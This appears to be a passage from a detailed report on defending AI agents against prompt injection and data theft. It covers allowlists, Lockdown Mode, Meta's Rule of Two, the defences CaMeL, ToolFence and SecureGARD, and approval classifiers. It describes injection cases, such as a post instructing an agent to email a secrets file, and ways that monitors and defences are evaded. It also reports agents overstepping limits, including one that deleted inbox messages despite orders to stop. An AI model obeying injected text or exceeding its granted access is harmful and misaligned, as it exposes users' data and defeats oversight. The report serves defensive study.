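These cases suggest that before approving a destination, a company should check whether anyone can open an account there, whether it accepts uploads or lets strangers see the requests it receives, and whether the company that runs it still owns its domain name. Google's coding product Antigravity would have failed this review in November 2025. Willison reports that its browser's default allowlist included a public service that lets anyone collect and inspect incoming requests.

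The same questions apply to preset allowlists. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist* warns that data can leave through commonly approved domains. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex offers a "common dependencies" list of the sites that programming work usually needs. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* argues that this list leaves several ways for data to get out, which security researchers have already demonstrated.

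Limits on the type of request help with some of these destinations. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex administrators can restrict the domains an agent reaches and the HTTP methods it uses, which distinguish fetching data from submitting it. Allowing only fetches would let an agent download packages from a code-hosting site but not upload files there. This restriction would not have helped against the service on Antigravity's list, because a fetch request can itself carry data and that service shows its incoming requests to strangers.

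### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

An allowlist for code does not restrict the agent's other tools. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts ChatGPT's browsing, image display and task-running features together. OpenAI introduced it for business and education plans in February 2026, and on 4 June began extending it to personal accounts and the business accounts that small companies set up themselves.

OpenAI's help page for Lockdown Mode lists restrictions meant to prevent "the final stage" of a data theft, in which the data leaves.

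| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Live web browsing | Only stored copies of pages |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources | Off |
| Agent mode, which carries out tasks over several steps | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Users can't approve network access |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse |

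Users can still upload files and generate images. Lockdown Mode also leaves ChatGPT's memory and the sharing of conversations unchanged.

The browsing restriction keeps requests inside OpenAI's network. When ChatGPT looks up a page, it gets a copy that OpenAI already holds, so a web address containing a customer's details never reaches the site's owner. But the copy may be old, and OpenAI warns that search results "may be limited, unavailable, or stale". If the courier announced a delay this morning, the support worker might get yesterday's notice and tell the customer that the parcel is on time.

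Losing agent mode is a larger sacrifice, because agent mode does the work instead of describing it. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says Lockdown Mode is meant for a small group of highly security-conscious users, such as executives or security teams at prominent organisations, and is unnecessary for most people. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, acknowledged "some tradeoffs on functionality and utility" in a post that Willison quotes, but thought them worthwhile for people at elevated risk.

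Willison welcomes the mode because fixed rules enforce it, rather than a model that an attacker might also fool. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. This seems fair, since OpenAI acknowledges that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, and labels those features "Elevated Risk". But risk depends on the data as well as the person. A support worker at a small retailer is less prominent than an executive but may handle thousands of customers' addresses.

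Connected apps are the main gap in company accounts. On personal and small-business accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through connected apps when either conflicts with its protections. In administrator-managed workspaces, it doesn't switch off every app, so the administrator has to choose which apps and actions stay available. OpenAI advises against any action in an app the company doesn't trust, and against changes in trusted apps if an attacker might see the result. It treats reading from trusted apps as a medium risk because this exposes data that could be stolen but doesn't itself publish anything.

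Under that guidance, the retailer's agent could search the customer database and, with some caution, save a draft that only the worker sees. Sending the reply would be high-risk because the customer receiving it might be the attacker.

Lockdown Mode doesn't stop prompt injection, so hidden instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer. OpenAI says data might still escape through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The mode has no effect on network access in Codex, so a company that puts its developers in Lockdown Mode has to restrict their coding agents separately.

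Users on personal and small-business accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat. This is convenient, but a persuasive email could lead someone to do so. A managed workspace can avoid relying on each person's judgement by assigning the mode as a role. OpenAI's restrictions then apply even if another of the person's roles would allow a restricted feature.

### What each level of access costs users

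The table ranks the main settings by how much they hinder users, from most to least. The ranking applies when a company uses each setting for everything the agent does, including web search and fetching.

| Setting | What users lose | Ways out that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Current information, new packages and outside services | Connectors, and links or images in the agent's output |
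| Package registries only | Everything online except packages | Any upload function the registries offer |
| Fixed list of destinations | Every site that nobody has added yet | Accounts and pages that outsiders control on approved sites |
| Read-only browsing of known addresses | Forms, logins and links found along the way | Small leaks through which pages the agent opens |
| Open access | Nothing | Any server on the internet |

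An agent can work without network access when the user already has the materials for the task, such as a spreadsheet of disputed charges to total. Blocking access can even improve productivity, since the Claude Code sandbox that reduced permission prompts denies network access by default. OpenAI also keeps Codex's cloud agents offline by default after the setup phase, and removes stored secrets from the environment before the agent starts.

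Allowing access only to package registries is a modest step up from working offline, and it mainly benefits programmers and analysts. An agent can install a charting library halfway through a task, where an offline agent would have to stop or write its own. This access also lets in code written by strangers, which then runs with access to whatever the agent can read. The support worker would gain almost nothing, because package registries don't carry the courier's notice.

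A fixed list hinders users less when their work is predictable and somebody adds new sites quickly. The retailer's agent needs one courier's page, so a list with one entry hardly limits its users. But researchers can't know beforehand where their next source is. Anthropic's *Network requirements*, which covers a Claude tool for scientific work, tells users on a network with a fixed list to expect some full-text articles to fail to download, because the free copies are on many different hosts.

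Allowlists vary widely in length. Docker offers a "balanced" preset for its sandboxes that blocks traffic by default but permits AI providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and cloud services. Developers will seldom notice such a list, but many of these sites host material for anyone who opens an account, so it is probably closer to open access than its name suggests. Who can add to a list also matters. In Anthropic's scientific tool, each member manages the list on their own computer by default and can paste in many new domains at once. Members don't have to wait for an administrator, but an attacker can try to persuade a single employee to add a domain.

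OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a compromise the company uses for its own staff. The policy permits expected destinations, blocks some outright and asks for approval of unfamiliar ones, while web fetches come from OpenAI's stored copies. Developers can get on with routine work and face only a small delay when they need something new. If unfamiliar sites come up many times a day, though, people may start approving them without looking.

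Read-only browsing of known addresses slows research less than a fixed list of approved sites, because nobody has to approve sites beforehand. Claude's web-fetching tool works this way. Willison explains that it opens only addresses the user typed or the search tool returned, so the agent can't leak private data by making up an address that contains it. The rule originally also let the tool follow links in pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used this loophole to extract a user's name, home city and employer, because the agent's choice among prepared links conveyed information. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links. Users now have to search for or paste each address, which is a nuisance when a useful page links to another.

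This setting lets in far more untrusted content than a short fixed list does. But it may leak less data than a long list that includes sites accepting uploads, so the more convenient setting for users is sometimes safer against theft. A company can also mix settings. The retailer could give the agent's code no network access and let a separate fetching tool open the courier's page, so the code could not send the spreadsheet anywhere.

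Open outbound access doesn't inconvenience users until something goes wrong. It is reasonable for an agent that compares published prices, for example, if the agent runs on a temporary machine that holds only public material and cannot reach the company's internal systems, because there is nothing confidential to steal. For an agent that reads customers' records, open access is usually only slightly more convenient than a well-maintained list of allowed sites, since most of the agent's work involves the same few sites every day.

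## Why capabilities are riskier together

The harm from open network access depends on what else the agent can reach. A security team that reviews each access request separately can therefore approve several reasonable requests and end up with an agent that an outsider can use to steal data.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the dangerous combination of reading private data, taking in untrusted content and being able to communicate externally in a way that could carry data away. An attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them, reading the private data and sending it out. The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of these abilities.

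The abilities can come from different tools, none of which is faulty. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent for recent social media posts about a security conference. The agent also has a tool that reads local files and one that sends email. An attacker has published a post that mentions the conference and tells any AI assistant to email a settings file to an outside address. The file contains keys to other services. The agent sends the file, and the user still gets the posts and notices nothing.

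Zhao and colleagues also examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers. They judged that 1,062 of the tools (8.7%) could be used in such an attack, and that 27.2% of the servers offered at least one. The count is from 2025, and public servers may differ from the connectors a company's main vendors supply.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a simpler case in which an agent queries a database and emails the results to someone who shouldn't have them. Each tool on its own may comply fully with the company's security policy.

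Willison lists more than a dozen products with this kind of flaw and notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. A vendor can't do that when a customer combines connectors from several vendors. A single connector can also have this flaw. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code and public issues, which strangers can file, and could open pull requests that made the private code public.

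### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned Willison's idea into a design rule, which also borrows from a rule that Google's Chromium team uses for browser code. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
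- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or an account. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent shouldn't work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions. A new session starts with none of the old session's text, including any hidden instructions.

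Meta's rule differs from the lethal trifecta mainly by covering changes an agent makes as well as messages it sends. Suppose a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to refund an order that arrived in perfect condition. If the retailer's agent can issue refunds but can't send anything out, it doesn't have the lethal trifecta, because no data can leave. It can still lose the retailer money, and Meta's rule wouldn't let it run unsupervised. Willison welcomed the addition in *Prompt injection* (2025) because the trifecta covers only data theft and attackers can do worse things.

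Meta illustrates the rule with three hypothetical agents.

| Agent | What it may do | What Meta restricts | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Search the web and use the customer's private details | Actions and outside communication | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent can't visit addresses it made up |
| Web research assistant | Read any site, fill in forms and send requests anywhere | Private data | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins |
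| Internal coding agent | Reach some production systems and change them | Untrusted content | A filter admits only material by trusted authors, and people review what it blocks by mistake |

The travel assistant loses the least, because people book too few trips for confirming them to become a chore. The research assistant can't open journals the user subscribes to. It also still has the user's question, which may itself be confidential if it concerns a planned takeover.

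The coding agent can work without interruption, as Meta intends, but filtering its input is difficult. Bug reports from customers are untrusted content, yet the agent needs to read them to identify what is broken.

For an agent that handles email, Meta suggests accepting messages only from trusted senders, keeping the agent away from real data, or having a person check any draft addressed to a stranger before the agent sends it. Only the third option would work for the retailer, because its customers are strangers and the agent needs their data to answer complaints.

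### Switching during a task

An agent can sometimes have all three properties in one session, as long as it never has them all at once. In Meta's example, the agent starts with access to the internet but not to internal systems. It then makes a one-way switch, losing its ability to communicate when it gains access to the internal systems.

The retailer's agent could first search several couriers' sites for news of delays, with no access to customer records. The harness would then cut off the network and open the customer's case, and the agent would draft its reply. If a courier's page contained a hidden instruction to send out customer records, that instruction would still be in the text the model processes, but by the time the agent had any records, it would have no way to send them.

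The switch has to be one-way because reconnecting the agent would give it both private data and a way to send that data out. The harness also has to enforce the switch, since a manipulated agent might ignore an instruction to stay offline. Under Meta's definition, the agent should also lose the ability to make changes, or text on the courier's page could still lead it to issue a refund. Users lose some flexibility. If the agent finds a second tracking number in the customer's file, it can't go back online to look it up, and the worker has to start a new session.

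### Harm the rule misses

Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent which reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. He added that an exception for that pair would make the rule less simple.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers access to any sensitive system, even if it holds no private data. An agent without that property can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

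Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection by definition, but it leaves companies with the harder question of which systems count as sensitive. Suppose the retailer has an agent that reads public comments on social media and replies from the company's account. It has no customer data, so a security team might conclude that it has only two of the properties. A hidden instruction could still make it promise everyone a free coat. The account would therefore have to count as a sensitive system, which a team that thinks of sensitivity in terms of data could easily miss.

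Meta also acknowledges that the rule doesn't address spam, excessive privileges, the agent's own mistakes or less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an answer. It adds that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

The Rule of Two does not cover mistakes, which matters especially for the internal coding agent. That agent reads only trusted material, so it satisfies the rule even though it can change production systems. A company could follow the rule exactly and still lose its production database to a mistake like the one reported at PocketOS.

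### Counting the paths

Counting the possible paths for data theft helps show the effect of combining capabilities. Suppose an agent has U capabilities that bring in untrusted content, S that read sensitive data and E that can send data out. A capability can count in more than one group. Data theft requires one from each group, so there are U × S × E possible paths.

Suppose the retailer gives its agent more access in stages.

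| What the agent has | U | S | E | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index-only web search and company files | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus email that can send | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| The same, plus code execution with open network | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| The same, plus a customer database fed by web forms | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| All of these, but with draft-only email and no open network | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

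Index-only search returns text written by strangers from stored copies, so it counts as U but not as E. Company files count as S. Email gets all three labels because outsiders write to the mailbox, the mailbox holds private messages, and the agent can send new ones. Each of the four paths in the second row starts from a web page or an incoming email, goes through a company file or the mailbox, and ends with an outgoing message.

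Access to the customer database adds ten paths, more than any other grant, even though it gives the agent no new way to send data out. The database holds sensitive records, and anyone can write into it through the web form, as the ForcedLeak researchers did with Salesforce's sales leads.

The table counts the code's network connection only as a way to send data out. Code can also fetch pages that contain hidden instructions, and counting that would raise the totals in the third and fourth rows to 12 and 24.

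The count also helps a company choose what to remove. Removing web search cuts the 18 paths to 12, while removing the email connector entirely cuts them to 4. Limiting email to drafts and closing the open network leaves no paths, and the worker keeps search, files, the database, code and most of the benefit of email.

However, the final total of zero is correct only if the retailer has found every way out. If it forgets that a supplier wrote some of the company files, U rises to 4 but the total stays at zero. If it forgets that its chat program loads outside images in the agent's replies, E becomes 1 and there are nine paths again. A search tool can also be a way out, as Notion's was.

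The count doesn't reflect how likely an attack is. A path that starts at a public web form counts the same as one that starts at a well-known courier's website, though attackers can use the form far more easily. The count also doesn't reflect the size of the loss, so a path to the canteen menu counts as much as a path to the payroll.

The count doesn't cover damage inside the organisation either. If the agent in the last row can edit customer records, a hidden instruction could make it corrupt them while the count stays at zero. Meta's rule would catch this, because the agent can change state. The count also leaves out anything the agent could get another agent to do. It works best for comparing two sets of permissions for the same agent and the same data.

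### Keeping all three capabilities

Some work needs all three abilities at once. An agent that answers routine complaints overnight has to read strangers' emails, look up private records and send replies. Some defences let it keep all three abilities but control how information moves between them by tracking where each piece of data came from.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses two models. If a worker at the retailer asked an agent to summarise and answer a complaint, one model would receive only that request and write a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, would read the customer's emails and return a summary. Separate software would run the program, label each value with its source and permitted readers, and check the labels before every tool call. A hidden instruction in an email could distort the summary but couldn't add a step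 to the program.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of agent tasks and injection attacks. The same model without CaMeL completed 84%. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, but it processed almost three times as much text. It also works less well when the right next step depends on what the agent finds, because its program is based only on the user's request.

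*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) is designed to keep the protection while letting the agent's plan change. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, how many times the agent may use it, and the allowed source of every sensitive value. Ordinary software then checks each action against the permissions.

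For example, a user asks for one payment of $100 to a company called BillPay. If injected text makes the agent propose the same payment to Mallory, the tool and the amount match but the recipient doesn't, so ToolFence blocks it. A list of permitted tools would have let the payment through. If the agent needs a step that the original permissions left out, a separate model, isolated from the agent, can approve it.

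In one experiment, removing the checks on sensitive values raised the attack success rate on one benchmark from 5.1% to 24.0%. In another, removing the ability to add permissions lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%.

ToolFence could express the rule that the agent may email only the customer whose case is open, which the retailer couldn't write as a list of approved domains. That wouldn't be enough if the customer were the attacker, because the agent could send someone else's records to the permitted address. Protection would then depend on stopping the agent from opening those records.

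*SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the conditions for an action are met. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send a payroll file to Dora, and an injected email supplies the attacker's address and claims that someone has verified it. SecureGARD doesn't accept that claim as proof. It holds the message until the agent has looked Dora up in the contacts, then blocks it because the addresses differ. Putting an action on hold can let the agent finish legitimate work that a simple yes-or-no check would have refused.

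### What the benchmarks measured

The table compares these systems on three benchmarks. AgentLAB spreads each attack over several records, such as emails and calendar entries, so that the harmful step looks like a normal part of the work. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses tasks that change as the agent works, and some of the outside instructions in them are ones the agent should follow. The AgentDojo and AgentLAB results come from Li and colleagues' ToolFence paper and use the model Qwen3-max. The AgentDyn results come from Xiong and colleagues and use Qwen3.8-Flash.

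| Benchmark | Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| AgentDojo | CaMeL | 43.1% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | ToolFence | 64.3% | 0% |
| AgentLAB | None | 62.4% | 76.3% |
| AgentLAB | CaMeL | 40.1% | 35.2% |
| AgentLAB | ToolFence | 61.1% | 29.4% |
| AgentDyn | None | 73.3% | 2.2% |
| AgentDyn | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | SecureGARD | 26.7% | 0% |

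ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent on a sample of AgentDojo tasks, while CaMeL took almost 13 times as long. ToolFence's main weakness is the long attacks in AgentLAB, more than a quarter of which still succeeded. An attacker can spread instructions over several records to make an unnecessary permission look necessary, and the reviewing model may approve it.

CaMeL's loss on AgentDojo is much larger here than the seven points reported earlier, so a company shouldn't assume that results for one model carry over to another. On AgentDyn, CaMeL completed no tasks. An agent that does no work can easily get a perfect security score, so the two columns have to be read together.

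SecureGARD did better, but it still completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, it completed 20.0% of AgentDyn tasks, against 46.7% without a defence. *AgentDyn* reports that nearly all the defences with near-perfect scores on earlier benchmarks struggled on its tasks. One reason may be that real work often requires following outside instructions. Li and colleagues mention a website that emails a one-time code and tells the user where to enter it. A defence that ignores every outside instruction would leave the user unable to log in.

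With Qwen3.8-Flash, SecureGARD eliminates a 2.2% attack success rate but also most of the agent's output, so it doesn't seem worth using on these figures. However, the 2.2% comes from a fixed set of attacks, and a real attacker can write new ones.

### Why fixed benchmarks flatter defences

Most benchmarks test every defence against the same prewritten attacks. A real attacker can study a defence and adjust the attack after each attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted in this way. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

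Those defences mainly tried to make a model resist or recognise malicious text. CaMeL, ToolFence and SecureGARD also check actions with ordinary software, which may be much harder to fool. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this. An automated attacker that learned from its failures made more than 20,000 attempts against nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in the application's code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. But the test used secrets planted in advance, and software can probably recognise these more easily than it can tell whether a sentence about a customer belongs in a particular email.

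Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against rules about what it may do. The average attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2% with Progent, and was 2.6% for an attack designed with Progent in mind. They describe this as a single small result, because they used a weak model and one hand-written attack template. They didn't try the stronger method of optimising the attack by computer.

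The strongest results for the newer systems don't yet include such a test. SecureGARD withstood 1,908 attacked runs on AgentDojo, but these were the same 477 attacks repeated four times, which is weak evidence that it would withstand a new one. Xiong and colleagues caution that observing no successful attacks does not guarantee security.

Their records of one set of 477 runs also show that the final check wasn't the only reason for the zero. In 26 of the runs, the agent took an action that fitted the attacker's goal, but none achieved it. An attacker who could see how close those attempts came might have improved them.

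The AgentLAB attacks were refined automatically against a different model and then left unchanged, yet 29.4% still worked against ToolFence. Attacks refined against ToolFence itself would probably work more often.

These systems also depend on labelling the user's own words as trustworthy. In one test of ToolFence's permissions, five harmful actions got through, all in a single task where the user's request contained the attacker's account number, described as a new landlord's. Recording where data came from cannot help when an attacker tricks the user into supplying the harmful text, as Anthropic's researcher tricked an employee.

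Vendors have begun to claim that agents can have the lethal trifecta and still be safe. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test three Anthropic models in Claude Code's auto mode with 72 injection scenarios Anthropic hadn't seen, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. An Anthropic employee said the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could stop a malicious package if a project's own instructions tell the agent to run it during tests.

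A defence that tracks where data came from would be a useful addition to the retailer's draft-only email. It would be a weaker reason to let the agent send replies on its own, at least until determined attackers have had time to try to get around it.

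## Approval of actions by people and by classifiers

The retailer's draft-only email already has an approval step, since nothing reaches a customer until the support worker presses send. Many agents require approval for almost every action. The harness shows the user what the agent proposes and runs the action only if the user agrees. This can stop both injected instructions and honest mistakes, but only if the user reads the prompts, and people stop reading prompts that appear all day.

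### Why approval prompts wear out

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of these prompts. When Claude proposed a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design. But a plan comes once, in ordinary prose, while the user is thinking about the task, whereas a command prompt interrupts the user during something else. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Security researchers call the result approval fatigue, meaning that people who see many similar prompts stop examining them and approve out of habit.

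Approval prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent run without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. To decide properly, the user would have to read the script.

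Many users respond by turning the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. As of June 2026, 43% of active command-line users had rules that allowed a whole interpreter such as Python, and another 5% allowed any shell command. Some of the unchecked sessions probably ran inside a container, where skipping prompts can be reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. OpenAI has the same problem with Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always let Codex start another copy of itself with the checks off.

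Knowing the risks of coding agents doesn't seem to make developers review the agents' actions more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). The rate was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

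The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts. The sample wasn't random and the developers described their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Even so, the results give little reason to expect awareness training to make people read prompts.

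*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. It compares two hypothetical guards, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. The second nominally provides more oversight, but the outcome is worse because the reviewer ends up approving everything.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The mode spends less of the user's attention by having a classifier answer most of the questions. Anthropic documents a fixed order in which Claude Code handles each proposed action:

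1. **Permission rules.** Users and administrators can write rules that allow, block or ask about particular actions. A matching rule usually settles the matter at once, although auto mode suspends rules that allow whole interpreters.
2. **Routine actions.** Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no approval, with exceptions for certain protected files and for the first read outside the project.
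3. **The classifier.** It judges almost everything else, including most shell commands and web requests.
4. **Fallback.** If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of web pages and files, which could contain injected instructions. If the retailer's agent tried to follow an instruction in a customer's email to post records to an outside server, the classifier wouldn't receive the email, but it could compare the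 proposed action with the worker's request. A separate detector scans incoming content and adds a warning when something looks like an injection.

This comparison helped the classifier stop an action inside Anthropic. An employee had asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control. No command in the exchange was malicious, but the role went far beyond the request.

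**When a user can lift a block.** By default, the classifier blocks actions such as production releases, mass deletions in cloud storage and force pushes, which overwrite the history of a shared code repository. A user can lift many of these blocks by naming the specific action. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch.

Anthropic also has hard denials for actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending the company's code or secrets to an outsider. A user who still wants to do one of these things has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denials. Anthropic warns administrators that a developer's exceptions can override an organisation's softer blocks. For anything that must never happen, it recommends a deny rule, which acts before the classifier.

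A limit stated only in conversation is weaker still. The classifier enforces instructions such as "don't push until I've looked", but it finds them by rereading the conversation, and they can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

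The classifier works in two passes to reduce false denials. A quick filter errs towards blocking, and a slower pass reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. When Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the second pass cut false denials from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, in a test on 52 such actions from real sessions.

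With only 52 cases, the classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a code change hasn't agreed to a force push. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model and changed its rules, so the current miss rate may be lower.

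At a false-denial rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one false denial. About 10% of sessions at Gusto included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. False denials alone could produce a figure of that size, so someone would have to read the denials to learn whether they were correct. Vorwerck quotes one Gusto engineer who thought the blocks he encountered were justified.

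Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, uses a separate agent to judge only the actions that would leave Codex's sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers had misled Auto-review into approving commands and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee.

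### From programmers to office workers

Since August 2026, Anthropic has extended the auto mode default in Claude Code to every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use its HIPAA configuration for US health data. On 22 October it announced that, from the following week, auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations.

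This brings approval by classifier to people who handle email and documents. Programmers can often undo an agent's mistake through version control, but nobody can undo an email that a customer has read. Anthropic's published test results are also specific to Claude Code. They may be a fair guide to how well the classifier recognises destructive commands, but the retailer can't use them to estimate how often the classifier would recognise one customer's address in a reply to another.

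### People against the classifier

Anthropic says that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. In one test, 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything harmful.

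The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would therefore have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943, and 110 dangerous commands would still have got past both.

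The testers had little reason to care, however, because the code wasn't theirs and losing a database in a test environment wouldn't have hurt them. Developers guarding their own projects probably refuse more than 13.6%. Anthropic also sells the product and designed the comparison, and the commands it used were clearly dangerous, so the 89% may not extend to subtler ones. In its March article, Anthropic was more modest and called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on a long series of quick approvals, but it didn't test how well a person judges a single action with time to think.

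In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The approval prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient.

| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
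|---|---|---|---|
| The user, on every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model, which referred some actions to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules that the user wrote beforehand | About 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The 59.6% is far above the testers' 13.6%. Clear wording and a short session may explain part of the difference, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were also mild. Most people were happy for the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, but fewer than half of those asked about every action approved a $25 lounge pass.

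In the middle row, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so the 53.9% again measures people's decisions, not what a model would have stopped alone. Standing rules did poorly for a similar reason. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postpones the decision until the user is busy with something else. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them.

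### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic examined real-world Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

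These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't mean that one manual session in sixteen ends in serious harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded or how often its systems flag sessions in each mode. If they flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower the 2.4%.

Users also choose the mode to suit the work, which probably inflates the 25% rise in pull requests and could distort this comparison too. If people switch to manual approval for live infrastructure, as the Gusto engineer does, mistakes there are more likely to be serious, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. A model did the grading, and Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with it. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, which is reassuring, but the same biases could produce a gap at every level.

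### Deliberate attacks

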